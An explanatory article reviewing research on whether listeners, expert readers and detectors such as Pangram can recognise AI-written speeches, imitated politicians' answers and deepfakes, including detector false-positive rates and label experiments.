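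No people judged any of these speeches. Koniaris and colleagues relied on automated measures, including a small language model that scored each speech from 1 to 10 on qualities such as coherence and authenticity, meaning whether it sounded like real parliamentary speech. The average scores were:

| Model | Coherence, before training | Authenticity, before | Authenticity, after |
|---|---|---|---|
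| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Yi 6B | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

Judging by the scores, the models wrote coherent but artificial-sounding speeches before the extra training, which then helped three of the five sound more authentic. But the judging model was told to treat generic phrases, perfect grammar and corporate language as signs of AI, so its scores partly measure how well a speech fits a stereotype. It also missed signs that would be obvious to anyone hearing the speech in the Commons. The speech on extremism was Qwen's top-scoring one from before the training, yet it opens by announcing that what follows is an example of how to write such a speech and ends by explaining which party's position it reflects.

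A low authenticity score from software may not mean that an audience would mind. In Bai and colleagues' study, word-counting software scored the AI messages far lower than the human ones, 7 against 30 out of 100, but readers' ratings of the authors' authenticity did not differ significantly.

The ParliaBench models are also poor stand-ins for a current chatbot. They are small, with between six and nine billion weights, and the version names that Koniaris and colleagues list appear to belong to models without the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. A leading chatbot is unlikely to leave stage directions in a speech.

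By one measure, speeches that a model wrote to the same prompt shared very little wording, with overlap scores of 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever makes them seem alike must lie mostly in tone and structure, which are harder to search for than a stock phrase. An openly persuasive tone may be conspicuous. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software recognizes persuasive text in six languages. Overtly persuasive text from language models could be easier to recognize than similar text by humans, while subtle persuasion from models was harder.

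Some of the blandness comes from the request and would remain with a better model. The teacher's two sentences include nothing about the town, the building or the children who do their homework there. Bai and colleagues' prompt named no speaker, so GPT-3 could avoid "I", but a speech for a retired teacher is a natural place for a memory or two. The program can stay general, or it can invent a shy pupil who learned to love books in the reading corner. If it invents the pupil, the teacher has to decide whether to tell the town about a child who never existed. The teacher could solve the problem by supplying a real pupil, but that goes beyond an ordinary prompt and means doing some of the work of writing the speech.

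## Imitated politicians in print, in sound and on video

A chatbot's training texts probably contain nothing about the retired teacher but a great deal about well-known politicians, so researchers can test whether people will accept a chatbot's words as those of a particular person. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues did this with *Question Time*, a BBC television programme on which politicians and other public figures answer questions from the audience.

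### Invented answers from *Question Time*

The researchers took 520 answers that 112 panellists had given on the programme in 2020 and 2021. About half the panellists were politicians, and the rest included business people, journalists, doctors and writers. For each answer, they had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write an imitation. In a standing instruction, they told the model it was an expert at mimicking people in debates and asked for about 200 words in a conversational tone. Each request included the audience's question and the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article. These prompts were somewhat more detailed than an ordinary one, but nobody picked among drafts. The researchers checked the answers for giveaways, such as the speaker's name or a refusal, found none and used all 520.

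In June 2024 a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers for authenticity (how likely it was that the speaker had really said this), coherence (how logically the answer flowed) and relevance (how well it addressed the question). They knew which panellist had supposedly given each answer. The researchers told them only that the material came from *Question Time*, so they had no particular reason to suspect AI.

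The table shows the size of the generated answers' advantage. A score of 0 would mean no advantage for either kind of answer, and a score of 1 would mean that the generated answer won every comparison that wasn't a tie.

| How people saw the answers | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Real and generated side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
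| One at a time, with the speaker's biography | 0.25 | not asked | not asked |

The imitations' lead in authenticity is the least certain of these results. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024), people who saw one answer without a biography rated whether the response was "authentic", which some may have taken to mean sincere. People who saw a biography rated a plainer statement, that the response came from the speaker described, and the lead in that group was less than half as large. The biography itself may also have reduced the lead. The safest conclusion is that the imitations passed as genuine at least as easily as the real answers did.

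Participants rated a real answer as clearly less authentic when the researchers put it under a different panellist's name than when it appeared under the right one, so they did not simply believe whatever they read. Knowing the speaker better didn't seem to help people spot the imitations, but there were too few such ratings to be sure. Usually only two people rated each answer in each set-up, and they agreed only modestly, so the averages are more reliable than the ratings of any single answer.

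An imitation could seem authentic even if it misrepresented the speaker. Participants thought that about half the generated answers differed in content from the real ones, but this had almost no bearing on how authentic they seemed. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of the 255 dissimilar pairs and found 13 in which the model had taken a different position from the panellist. If those 50 were typical, about 13% of all the imitations attributed the wrong position to a public figure. A voter who sees an invented quotation online may have no way of knowing that it is wrong. The model made these errors without being told to push a particular view, and the researchers did not test whether people would still believe answers written to serve somebody's agenda.

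The two sets of answers also differed in their language. The panellists used phrases such as "I think" far more often than the model did, which fits Bai and colleagues' GPT-3 messages, where "I" was rare. The model used a wider vocabulary and more abstract nouns, such as "improvement" where a speaker might say "improve". It also often repeated every important word in the question. Sentence complexity did not differ significantly. Software that classifies text as human or machine-written sorted the answers with 89% accuracy, so the text contained clues to its origin. The participants, who weren't looking for a machine, did not rate the imitations lower because of those clues.

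### After the reveal

Participants then answered questions about AI in public debates. Most said they were familiar with AI, and most doubted it could contribute anything valuable to such debates. More than 85% thought any use of it should be disclosed. When the researchers showed them which answers GPT-4 Turbo had written and asked the same questions again, over 90% kept their opinions.

Nobody rated the answers again after learning who wrote them, so the experiment could not measure whether disclosure lowered their ratings. The repeated questions were about AI in general, and people who have just stated an opinion may repeat it partly to be consistent. Those who did change their minds tended to become more favourable to AI in debates and keener on regulating it.

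The optional comments show more of a reaction. Of the 248 people who wrote one, 66 said the AI's answers were better than the human ones, 39 worried about deception, and 26 said they couldn't tell AI from people. Seven wrote that the high coherence had made them suspicious, though in 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, Herbold recalled that only one or two people had guessed. People wrote these comments after the reveal, so hindsight may partly explain even those seven.

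### Is it only live talk against polished prose?

The comparison is weakened by the fact that the panellists were speaking unscripted on television, while the model was composing text to be read. Herbold told 404 Media that the setting was "a bit unfair" and that the researchers had expected the model to do somewhat better on coherence. Dolan (2026), in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, suggests that the imitations may have seemed more authentic because they read like edited press releases. IBM's test of Project Debater had a similar problem, since its raters read transcripts of what the human experts had said aloud.

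The difference between live talk and composed prose could easily explain most of the gap in coherence. A transcript includes a speaker's abandoned sentences without the tone of voice that made them clear.

Time to prepare explains less of the gap in relevance. In 14 of the 50 pairs the researchers examined, only the model addressed the question, while in two only the panellist did. Politicians often avoid a question deliberately, and more time might only help them do so more smoothly. But the prompt contained repeated instructions to answer the question and nothing else, so the model's high relevance scores partly reflect those instructions.

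Authenticity is harder to explain this way. The participants knew the answers came from a television debate, so untidy sentences should have made an answer seem more authentic. If polish made the imitations more believable, the participants must have been comparing them with how they expect a politician to sound in print. Herbold and colleagues found that neither the length of the answers nor spelling errors explained the ratings, and they conclude that differences in style did not influence the judgements. However, their results show only that the model's style did not lower its ratings, and it may well have raised them.

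A fairer test would compare the imitations with the panellists' written answers or prepared speeches. The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Bai and colleagues, in which messages written by people and by GPT-3 persuaded readers about equally well. Those experiments measured persuasion, but they give some reason to expect that the imitations would have a smaller lead over prepared speeches. The unfair comparison still matters outside the laboratory, because voters often see short written quotations from live interviews, and an invented quotation would compete with those.

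### Real and fabricated recordings

A deepfake is a recording that software has made or altered so that a person appears to say something they never said. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 participants to find out how well people can recognize one. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers put their plans on record beforehand.

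Most of the material came from 32 clips of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, averaging 21 seconds. Half were genuine. For the others, voice actors impersonating the presidents read invented statements, and software altered the lips in real footage to match. The researchers later made improved versions, some with voices that software cloned from recordings of the presidents.

The first experiment presented the clips in different forms, from a transcript to a video with sound. The 501 participants knew that half the clips were fake and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Another 41,313 people who found the research website took the same test, though this part was not preregistered. A later experiment used the cloned voices. Its 1,006 participants received no feedback and did not know how many clips were fake. The table shows how often people correctly judged a clip real or fake.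 A range means that results differed between versions with and without subtitles.

| What people were given | Actors' voices, 501 recruits | Actors' voices, website visitors | Cloned voices, 1,006 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64–69% | 65% | 62% |
| Sound only | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 85–86% | 82–83% | 74% |

Chance is 50% in the first two columns. In the experiment with cloned voices, fakes made up 20% of the clips for some participants and 80% for others. Always answering "real" would therefore have scored about 50% overall.

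People did poorly with transcripts because they could only judge whether the words sounded like something Biden or Trump would say. This was an unreliable guide because the researchers had included statements that fitted each man's known views and others that clashed with them, among both the real clips and the fakes. The website visitors scored below chance on the transcripts, which suggests that the words often misled them. In a related experiment, the real clip that people most often mistook for a fake was a private remark by Barack Obama to Dmitry Medvedev that a microphone had picked up.

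Sound and pictures gave people other things to check, such as whether an actor reproduced a famous person's pitch, rhythm and accent, and whether the altered lips moved convincingly. In a video with sound, people could also notice when the voice and the face didn't match. Groh and colleagues add that people generally make better perceptual judgements when they can combine sight and hearing.

Better fakes reduced this advantage. People did 24 percentage points better with sound alone than with a transcript when actors supplied the voices, but only 7 points better when software did. The lack of feedback in the later experiment may explain part of that difference. But when another experiment tested both kinds of voice under the same conditions, its 302 participants recognized 83% of the improved videos with actors' voices and only 72% of those with cloned voices. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and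 colleagues (2023) found that 529 listeners caught artificial voices 73% of the time. The researchers expected the task to become harder as the technology improved. All these fakes date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages probably overstate how well people would do against the best fakes of 2026.

People also noticed much less when nobody had asked them to look for fakes. Groh and colleagues asked 200 participants only what came to mind after each clip. Participants expressed suspicion in 32% of their responses to fake videos with sound, compared with 6% for real ones. The figures for transcripts were 7% and 5%. Some participants saw an obvious deepfake at the start, which also raised their suspicion of the real clips by about 6 percentage points. A general warning about fakes can therefore make people trust honest speakers somewhat less.

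### Who wrote the fake speeches

Participants in these experiments did not have to decide whether a machine had written the words. In a preprint with the same title, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) explain that they took the fake statements from political pundits and fact-checking sources, choosing ones that resembled the presidents' ways of speaking but misrepresented their positions. So people had written the words in the fake clips, and software supplied only the lip movements and, in some versions, the voices.

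A clip counted as real if Biden or Trump had said the words on camera, whether or not a speechwriter had drafted them. By the same standard, a video of the teacher giving the library talk would be real, even though a chatbot wrote every word.

### A real speaker with machine-written words

Goffman's three roles help separate these cases. In a deepfake, the person on screen is not the animator, author or principal of the words. The imitated *Question Time* answers had no animator, and they attributed positions to panellists who had never agreed to state them. At the town meeting, the teacher does speak the words and does oppose the closure, so only the author differs from what the audience assumes.

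When a real person delivers a speech that a machine wrote, the audience has no cloned voice or altered mouth to check for flaws. It can judge who wrote the speech only from the words and what it knows about the speaker. The 85% accuracy that people reached with the early deepfakes therefore gives no reason to expect that a live audience would recognize a chatbot's speech. Most research on how well people judge authorship from words has used essays.

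Seeing real footage of a politician may even make people more likely to believe the voice, whether or not it is real. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues took genuine footage of the presidents and replaced the original voice with an actor's in half the clips. The 206 participants thought they were hearing an actor in 55% of the sound-only clips but in only 45% of the videos. Their overall accuracy was about 80% in both formats.

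*Mistaking Minds and Machines* (Schroeder and Epley, 2016) found that people were more likely to think a human had created a text when they heard it spoken than when they read it, even when a computer had generated it. Watching a person perform the script in a silent, subtitled video didn't have this effect, and neither did speech without natural variation in pace and intonation. These experiments are from before ChatGPT, and listeners who now know what chatbots can write may be harder to convince that a human wrote what they hear.

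In an essay for Chicago Booth, Epley argues that tone, volume and pace are signs of a thinking mind. He and Schroeder recorded business students' pitches to employers and had the students write pitches meant for reading. Evaluators who heard the students thought them more intelligent and were more interested in hiring them than evaluators who read the transcripts or the written pitches. Adding video made little difference. The *Question Time* panellists' answers may therefore have made a weaker impression in print than they did aloud, though the model's answers might also have seemed better if someone had read them aloud well.

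In the teacher's case, the signs that Epley describes are accurate. The person at the microphone is thinking, understands the argument and may feel strongly about it. The audience is mistaken only if it infers that this person also chose the words.

Eyes fixed on the page or a stumble over a word the speaker would never normally use might raise suspicion, but they show at most that the speaker is reading an unfamiliar script. A legislator reading a chatbot's text may look and sound exactly like one reading an aide's draft. Questions afterwards can reveal that a speaker doesn't understand the argument, but that can also happen with a speech ghostwritten by a person, and a speaker who has studied the chatbot's text may answer well.

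*The machine and the masses* (Tasnif, 2026), an undergraduate honours thesis from the University of Texas at Arlington, compared AI-generated and human-written political rhetoric and reports that the AI-generated speech did better when people heard it as audio. This is weak support for the idea that spoken delivery suits machine-written words, because the abstract does not give the number of participants or the size of the difference, or explain how the speeches were chosen and who voiced them. A better reader for the AI-generated speech or a weak set of human speeches could produce the same result.

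Tasnif also reports that ratings depended more on who people thought had written a speech than on who had written it. If participants were guessing, some may have rated a speech lower because they thought an AI had written it, while others may have disliked the speech first and then concluded that an AI had written it. An experiment that labelled speeches as written by a human or an AI could tell these possibilities apart.

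## Who can tell a machine-written essay from a human one

Most people do little better than guessing when they have only the text to judge by. A few people do far better, as do the best AI detectors (software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text). This matters for speeches because someone who accuses a speaker of using a chatbot might be a listener with a hunch, a heavy chatbot user who recognizes the style, or somebody who has pasted the transcript into a detector.

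### Ordinary readers and teachers

The best-known tests of ordinary readers used models that are now several generations old. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) describes six experiments in which 4,600 participants read self-presentations, the short texts people write about themselves for dating or job profiles, and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. They were right 50 to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), they followed intuitive rules that didn't work, such as taking personal pronouns as a sign of a human writer.

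That rule might have worked on Bai and colleagues' policy messages, in which GPT-3 hardly ever wrote "I". It can't help much with self-presentations, or with a speech in which a retired teacher talks about the library, because almost any writer, human or AI, has to use "I" in them.

Readers did no better in a more recent study, *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), which collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people. Their ratings of human-written and machine-written texts almost completely overlapped. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, then fell after about 30 as tired participants increasingly answered "fake". But participants judged only about two texts each on average, so this pattern comes from the few who judged many texts.

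Teachers and other professionals might be expected to do better, since they read this kind of writing for a living. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognize AI-generated text, images and voices. Several of them tested professionals:

| Judges | What they read | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 63 university lecturers | Excerpts resembling German theses | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human texts |
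| 60 trainee teachers | Essays in the style of 17-year-olds | 49.9% |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% |
| 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Full research manuscripts | 54% |
| 2 raters for a physical therapy programme | Personal statements | 97% and 99% |

Knowing the subject evidently doesn't help much, and neither does knowing about language in general. Applied linguists also failed to recognize AI-written research abstracts in an earlier study that *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) cites.

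Ramos counted 24 accuracy estimates for text and found only two that were clearly above 50%. This count slightly understates people's ability, because Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size even where each judge read many texts. The two physical therapy raters, for example, were almost always right but don't count as clearly better than chance. A fairer summary is that professionals usually score between 50 and 65%, with rare exceptions. For texts used to judge a writer's ability, such as application statements and academic work, Ramos gives an average accuracy of 58%.

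In one of the two clear successes, people did much better when they knew to look for a machine. Women who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been told. The study had only 21 participants, but the result fits Groh and colleagues' finding that people seldom noticed fake videos when nobody had asked them to look. Audiences at town meetings usually aren't warned that a speech might be machine-written.

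### People who write with chatbots every day

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a group of readers who could tell AI-written articles from human ones. They collected 150 articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro (an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers) write a counterpart from the same title and subtitle, at about the same length and for the same publication. They divided the 300 articles into five batches of 60, each half human-written. In two batches, the AI articles were also altered to make them harder to recognize.

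The readers were freelancers, paid $2 per article. They labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced them and wrote a paragraph of explanation. Nobody told them which answers were right.

Five people read the first batch. Four of them did not use chatbots for writing, if they used them at all. They could barely tell the AI articles from the human ones, flagging 57% of the former and just over half of the latter as AI-written, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth person edited AI-written text every day and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well. On average, the five experienced readers recognized 93% of the AI articles in this batch and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

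These five then read the other four batches. Across all 300 articles, they scored as follows:

| Judge | AI articles recognized | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Annotator 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Annotator 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| Annotator 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Annotator 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% |

A majority vote of the annotators misclassified only one of 300 articles, which o1-pro had written. Individual annotators were less reliable. Annotator 2 wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Annotator 3 treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, which worked until they appeared in o1-pro's articles. Annotator 3 then recognized only 17% of o1-pro's unaltered articles. Voting corrected these mistakes because the annotators paid attention to different things.

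The annotators mentioned vocabulary most often in their explanations (53%), followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%). They noticed words such as "testament" and "crucial", lists of exactly three items, and sentences built on "it's not just this, it's this". They were also suspicious of faultless grammar, vaguely optimistic endings and quotations in which every expert sounded like the article. One annotator noticed that the models kept giving invented people the same names, and an Emily or a Sarah did appear in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

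The inexperienced readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experienced annotators knew which words the models overused. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more correctly than machines, when the reverse was true. They suspected anything written in a neutral tone, even though a lot of good journalism is neutral.

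### Why these readers did so much better

Experience with AI writing is the most likely explanation for the result. Somebody who edits chatbot drafts every day has seen thousands of texts they knew came from a chatbot, while a lecturer marking theses rarely finds out which ones a chatbot wrote. The articles were also longer than the self-presentations in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, and having to write a paragraph of explanation makes people read carefully. But neither fact can explain the result, because the four inexperienced readers had the same articles and task and were still close to chance.

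The study compared only five heavy users with four other people, so it doesn't show that every heavy user has this skill. The first heavy user did so well that the researchers recruited four more. Those four were chosen for their background and also did well, which is better evidence than the first person's result. All the articles were polished American journalism, and nobody has shown that the same people could judge a speech they heard once.

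No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with human experts and models released in 2026. Some of the words that gave away GPT-4o are probably less reliable signs now. In *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, Ruberry (2026) reports that AI text keeps summarizing points it has already made, a newer sign that the writer Derek Thompson learned of from a detector company's founder. Experienced readers may be able to keep up with such changes, since they see each new model's writing as they work. But Annotator 3's collapse shows how quickly a reliable sign can stop working, and the annotator had no way of noticing.

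### What software can measure

Kendro and colleagues' results help explain how software can find differences that most readers miss. They gave 240 people and four ChatGPT models the same essay question, whether broad knowledge is better than specializing in one subject. The models wrote 120 essays in response to a plain request. The researchers measured six features of each text's vocabulary, including how many different words it used, how evenly it used them and how soon it repeated them. The AI essays differed from the human ones on all six, and the two newest models differed the most. Among the human writers, neither education level nor having English as a first language made a significant difference.

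Part of the gap may be due to effort, since the people were answering an online survey and had little reason to search for a better word. Even so, few readers would notice how evenly a writer distributes words, which a computer can measure instantly.

Pangram, the commercial detector at the centre of most arguments in 2026, is a neural network trained on millions of human and AI texts. Like other commercial detectors, it doesn't rely on a short list of measurements such as those above. It scores each text and labels it AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (human texts wrongly labelled AI-written) but lets more AI text through.

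In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram and three other detectors and declared no financial interest in any of them. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four models write a counterpart to each. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero, a competitor, missed a similar share. A free detector trained on text from GPT-2 flagged 95% of the human passages.

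Later tests used newer versions of the detectors. The research group Epoch AI took 495 passages that 99 established writers had published before ChatGPT, and gave three 2026 models short, plain requests to write on similar subjects. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on web pages from a control period, when almost no pages should have been AI-written. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Pangram 4.1 on English texts that they were confident people had written. The table shows how many human texts each detector wrongly flagged as AI-written.

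| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (3.8%) |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 | 2 (0.01%) | not tested | not tested |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

In Epoch AI's test of AI-text detectors, Pangram missed none of the 297 passages that AI wrote in response to a plain request, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. All three missed more when the text didn't come from a plain request. Of the 19 human-written passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged as AI, 16 were fiction, so a detector's average over several kinds of writing can hide a serious problem with one of them.

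Detectors also miss some machine-written text. Pangram 4 caught only about 71% of the non-English machine text in the web study. And a detector may not recognize text from a model it hasn't been trained on. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) found in *Hitting a Moving Target* that Pangram labelled only 34% of that model's texts as AI-written or AI-assisted, though it was almost perfect on older models.

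Chatbots have become good at detecting AI-written text. When Russell and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o whether AI had written each of their articles, it caught 71% of the AI ones and wrongly flagged 7% of the human ones. By late 2026, Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one human text out of 9,687. A chatbot can also explain its answer, but the explanation can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

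Desai and colleagues asked AI models who wrote the prose of each text and who came up with its ideas. In Goffman's scheme, the author does both. On a sample of 860 texts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94% of the time and about the ideas 97% of the time. The hardest case for most models was a story that a person had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas correctly in 98% of these, compared with 30 to 80% for the other leading models. A teacher who took every argument from a chatbot but wrote the talk personally might therefore pass a check on the prose and fail one on the ideas.

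### The dispute over Pangram

Pangram's own figures are even better than the independent ones. Writing for the company, Emi (2025) put its false positive rate at about one in 10,000 in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. For Pangram 4, the company claims a rate of one in 24,000 (0.0041%) and says the detector catches 99.66% of AI text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. The company measured the false positive rate on a million samples of English web text, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*. The two errors in 20,100 pages from the independent web study are compatible with a rate of one in 24,000, but also with one several times higher.

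People have begun to treat a positive result from an AI detector as proof. In October 2026, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a story that Pangram flagged as almost entirely AI-generated. Kundizeza says the story is entirely his own work, and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) raises the question of whom readers should trust. The detector's low false positive rate makes the flag evidence against him, but doesn't prove that he used AI. At the company's own rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about 41 of every million human-written texts.

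In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026), the blogger Freddie deBoer describes how a reader accused him of using AI in a year-old essay because Pangram, an AI detector, had labeled a passage of about 300 words 100% AI-written. DeBoer, who says he never uses AI to write or edit, tested the passage and got the same result. But Pangram labeled the whole essay of about 5,000 words 100% human, and when he split the passage into pieces, it labeled those human too. Pangram reported high confidence in its results for both the passage and the whole essay.

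Pangram's method offers a likely explanation. Pangram divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and scores each one, according to *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* by NeurIPS (2026), a large AI research conference. DeBoer's passage would fill a single window when submitted alone. In the full essay, a window boundary could fall in the middle of the passage, so that each half was scored with the text around it. If the passage were split into smaller pieces, the software would have less text to score in each one.

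This may explain the contradiction, but one of the two verdicts was still wrong, and the software reported it with high confidence. The mistake was in the verdict on the essay if AI wrote the passage, or in the verdict on the passage if deBoer wrote it. The problem remains in a later version, Pangram 4.1. In small trials, *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) found that this version put identical sentences in different categories when the text around them changed.

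DeBoer also found it fairly easy to write passages himself that Pangram flagged. The company's figure could still be right, because it describes ordinary documents, not texts written to find errors. But accusers don't choose texts at random either. Someone who tests an essay section by section, or checks hundreds of writers, has many chances to find a false positive and will probably publish only that result.

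Pangram's "100%" is the share of the text it has flagged, though many people read it as certainty. NeurIPS points out that the figure means every window scored above the threshold, not that AI wrote every word. The library talk, at roughly 400 words, would fill one or two windows, so "100% AI" might rest on a single judgement.

### Text that is partly human

Disagreement is greatest over texts that a person wrote and a chatbot then edited. Pangram's makers say that version 4 can distinguish lightly polished text from fully AI-written text. Version 3.1 already had separate labels for writing with light and moderate AI help (Pangram, 2026).

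NeurIPS tested the AI-text detector Pangram before enforcing a rule that allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. It took passages from ten papers published before ChatGPT and had GPT-5.5 edit them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages with permitted edits. It had also flagged none of 159 complete papers from 2022. NeurIPS then rejected 178 submissions, 18% of the total, and asked for evidence of human work on another 123.

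*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of its research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in their original form, but after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. The study used a lower threshold than NeurIPS (0.5 instead of 0.75), and its editing requests may have produced bigger changes. NeurIPS tested only ten passages, so it could also have missed a fairly common error.

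Scores also depend on the size of the windows. When NeurIPS used windows of about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 43% to 13%. With smaller windows, a few AI-written sentences are less likely to get the text around them flagged as AI-written, but the software also misses more AI writing.

Whether a label is an error depends partly on how AI writing is defined. Desai and colleagues count a test text as AI prose after any AI editing, even when the model changed only 2% of the words, whereas Pangram requires more editing before it applies an AI label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted, but many more when "mixed" counted too. If the teacher wrote the library talk and a chatbot corrected the grammar, "Did AI write this?" has no simple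 answer, even as a percentage.

Detectors also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI and half as human. The two detectors differed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as AI and GPTZero as human. The comparison can't show which was right. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, objects that four Pangram employees helped write the study, whose results brought the company a lot of publicity. One of Desai's co-authors also works at Pangram. The tests by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas are therefore stronger evidence on this question, and both support Pangram's claim that it very rarely labels text as AI when it was written without any AI help.

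### How often an accusation is right

Even a reliable judge can be wrong about most of the speeches it flags if machine-written speeches are rare. Suppose a quarter of all speeches are machine-written and a listener is right 60% of the time about both kinds, roughly as the lecturers were about theses. Out of 100 speeches, the listener recognizes 15 of the 25 machine-written ones and wrongly suspects 30 of the 75 that people wrote. The listener therefore flags 45 speeches and is right about 15 of them, or one in three.

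In general, if *b* is the share of speeches that are machine-written, *h* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of accusations that are right is:

*b* × *h* ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The listener's suspicion raises the chance that a speech is machine-written from 25% to 33%, but a person is still twice as likely to have written it.

The next table repeats the calculation for better judges. The experienced annotator's scores are the averages from Russell and colleagues' first batch. Originality.ai's rates come from Epoch AI. GPTZero's come from Jabarian and Imas's test on Claude Opus 4, the model whose texts GPTZero missed most often. Pangram's false positive rate comes from the web study, and its catch rate comes from Desai and colleagues.

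| Judge | Machine-written texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Accusations that are right if 25% of speeches are machine-written | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener | 60% | 40% | 33% | 1.5% |
| One experienced annotator | 93% | 3.3% | 90% | 22% |
| Originality.ai | 99.7% | 3.8% | 90% | 21% |
| GPTZero | 97% | 0.7% | 98% | 58% |
| Pangram | 97% | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 99% |

How reliable a detector's flags are depends mostly on its false positive rate. Originality.ai detects more AI text than Pangram in this table, but if only one speech in 100 is machine-written, about four out of five speeches Originality.ai flags are human-written.

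Asking several listeners wouldn't help much. If five people who are each right 60% of the time judge independently and vote, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Listeners who share a mistaken rule, such as suspecting any neutral tone, aren't independent, so asking more of them would help even less.

None of these tests used speeches, so the detectors' results may not carry over to them, including those given in parliamentary debates. Pangram itself warns that templated writing is more likely to produce false positives, and many speeches follow a template: the speaker thanks the hosts, honours the occasion, makes a few points and ends on a hopeful note. The rates in the table are also averages over many writers. Someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's is more likely to be falsely accused than the average suggests, and could face that risk with every speech.

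## The same words under a human name and an AI name

Accusing a speaker of using a chatbot, rightly or wrongly, changes what the audience believes about the speech even though its wording stays the same. Label experiments measure how that belief affects people's judgment of a text. In the most informative ones, researchers take one text by a person and one by an AI and show each under both a human and an AI label, with a separate group of people seeing each of the four combinations.

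Suppose researchers did this with two talks against closing the library, one by the retired teacher and one by a chatbot, and asked for ratings of quality out of 10. The ratings in this table are invented:

| | Told that a person wrote it | Told that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's talk | 6 | 5 |
| Chatbot's talk | 7 | 6 |

The chatbot's talk scores a point higher than the teacher's under either label (compare within each column), so people like it better as a piece of writing. Both talks score a point lower under the AI label (compare within each row). This drop is the disclosure penalty, and it applies to the teacher's talk even though the AI label is false.

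If the researchers had used only true labels, they would have compared the teacher's 6 with the chatbot's 6 and found no difference, because the chatbot's advantage and the penalty would have cancelled out.

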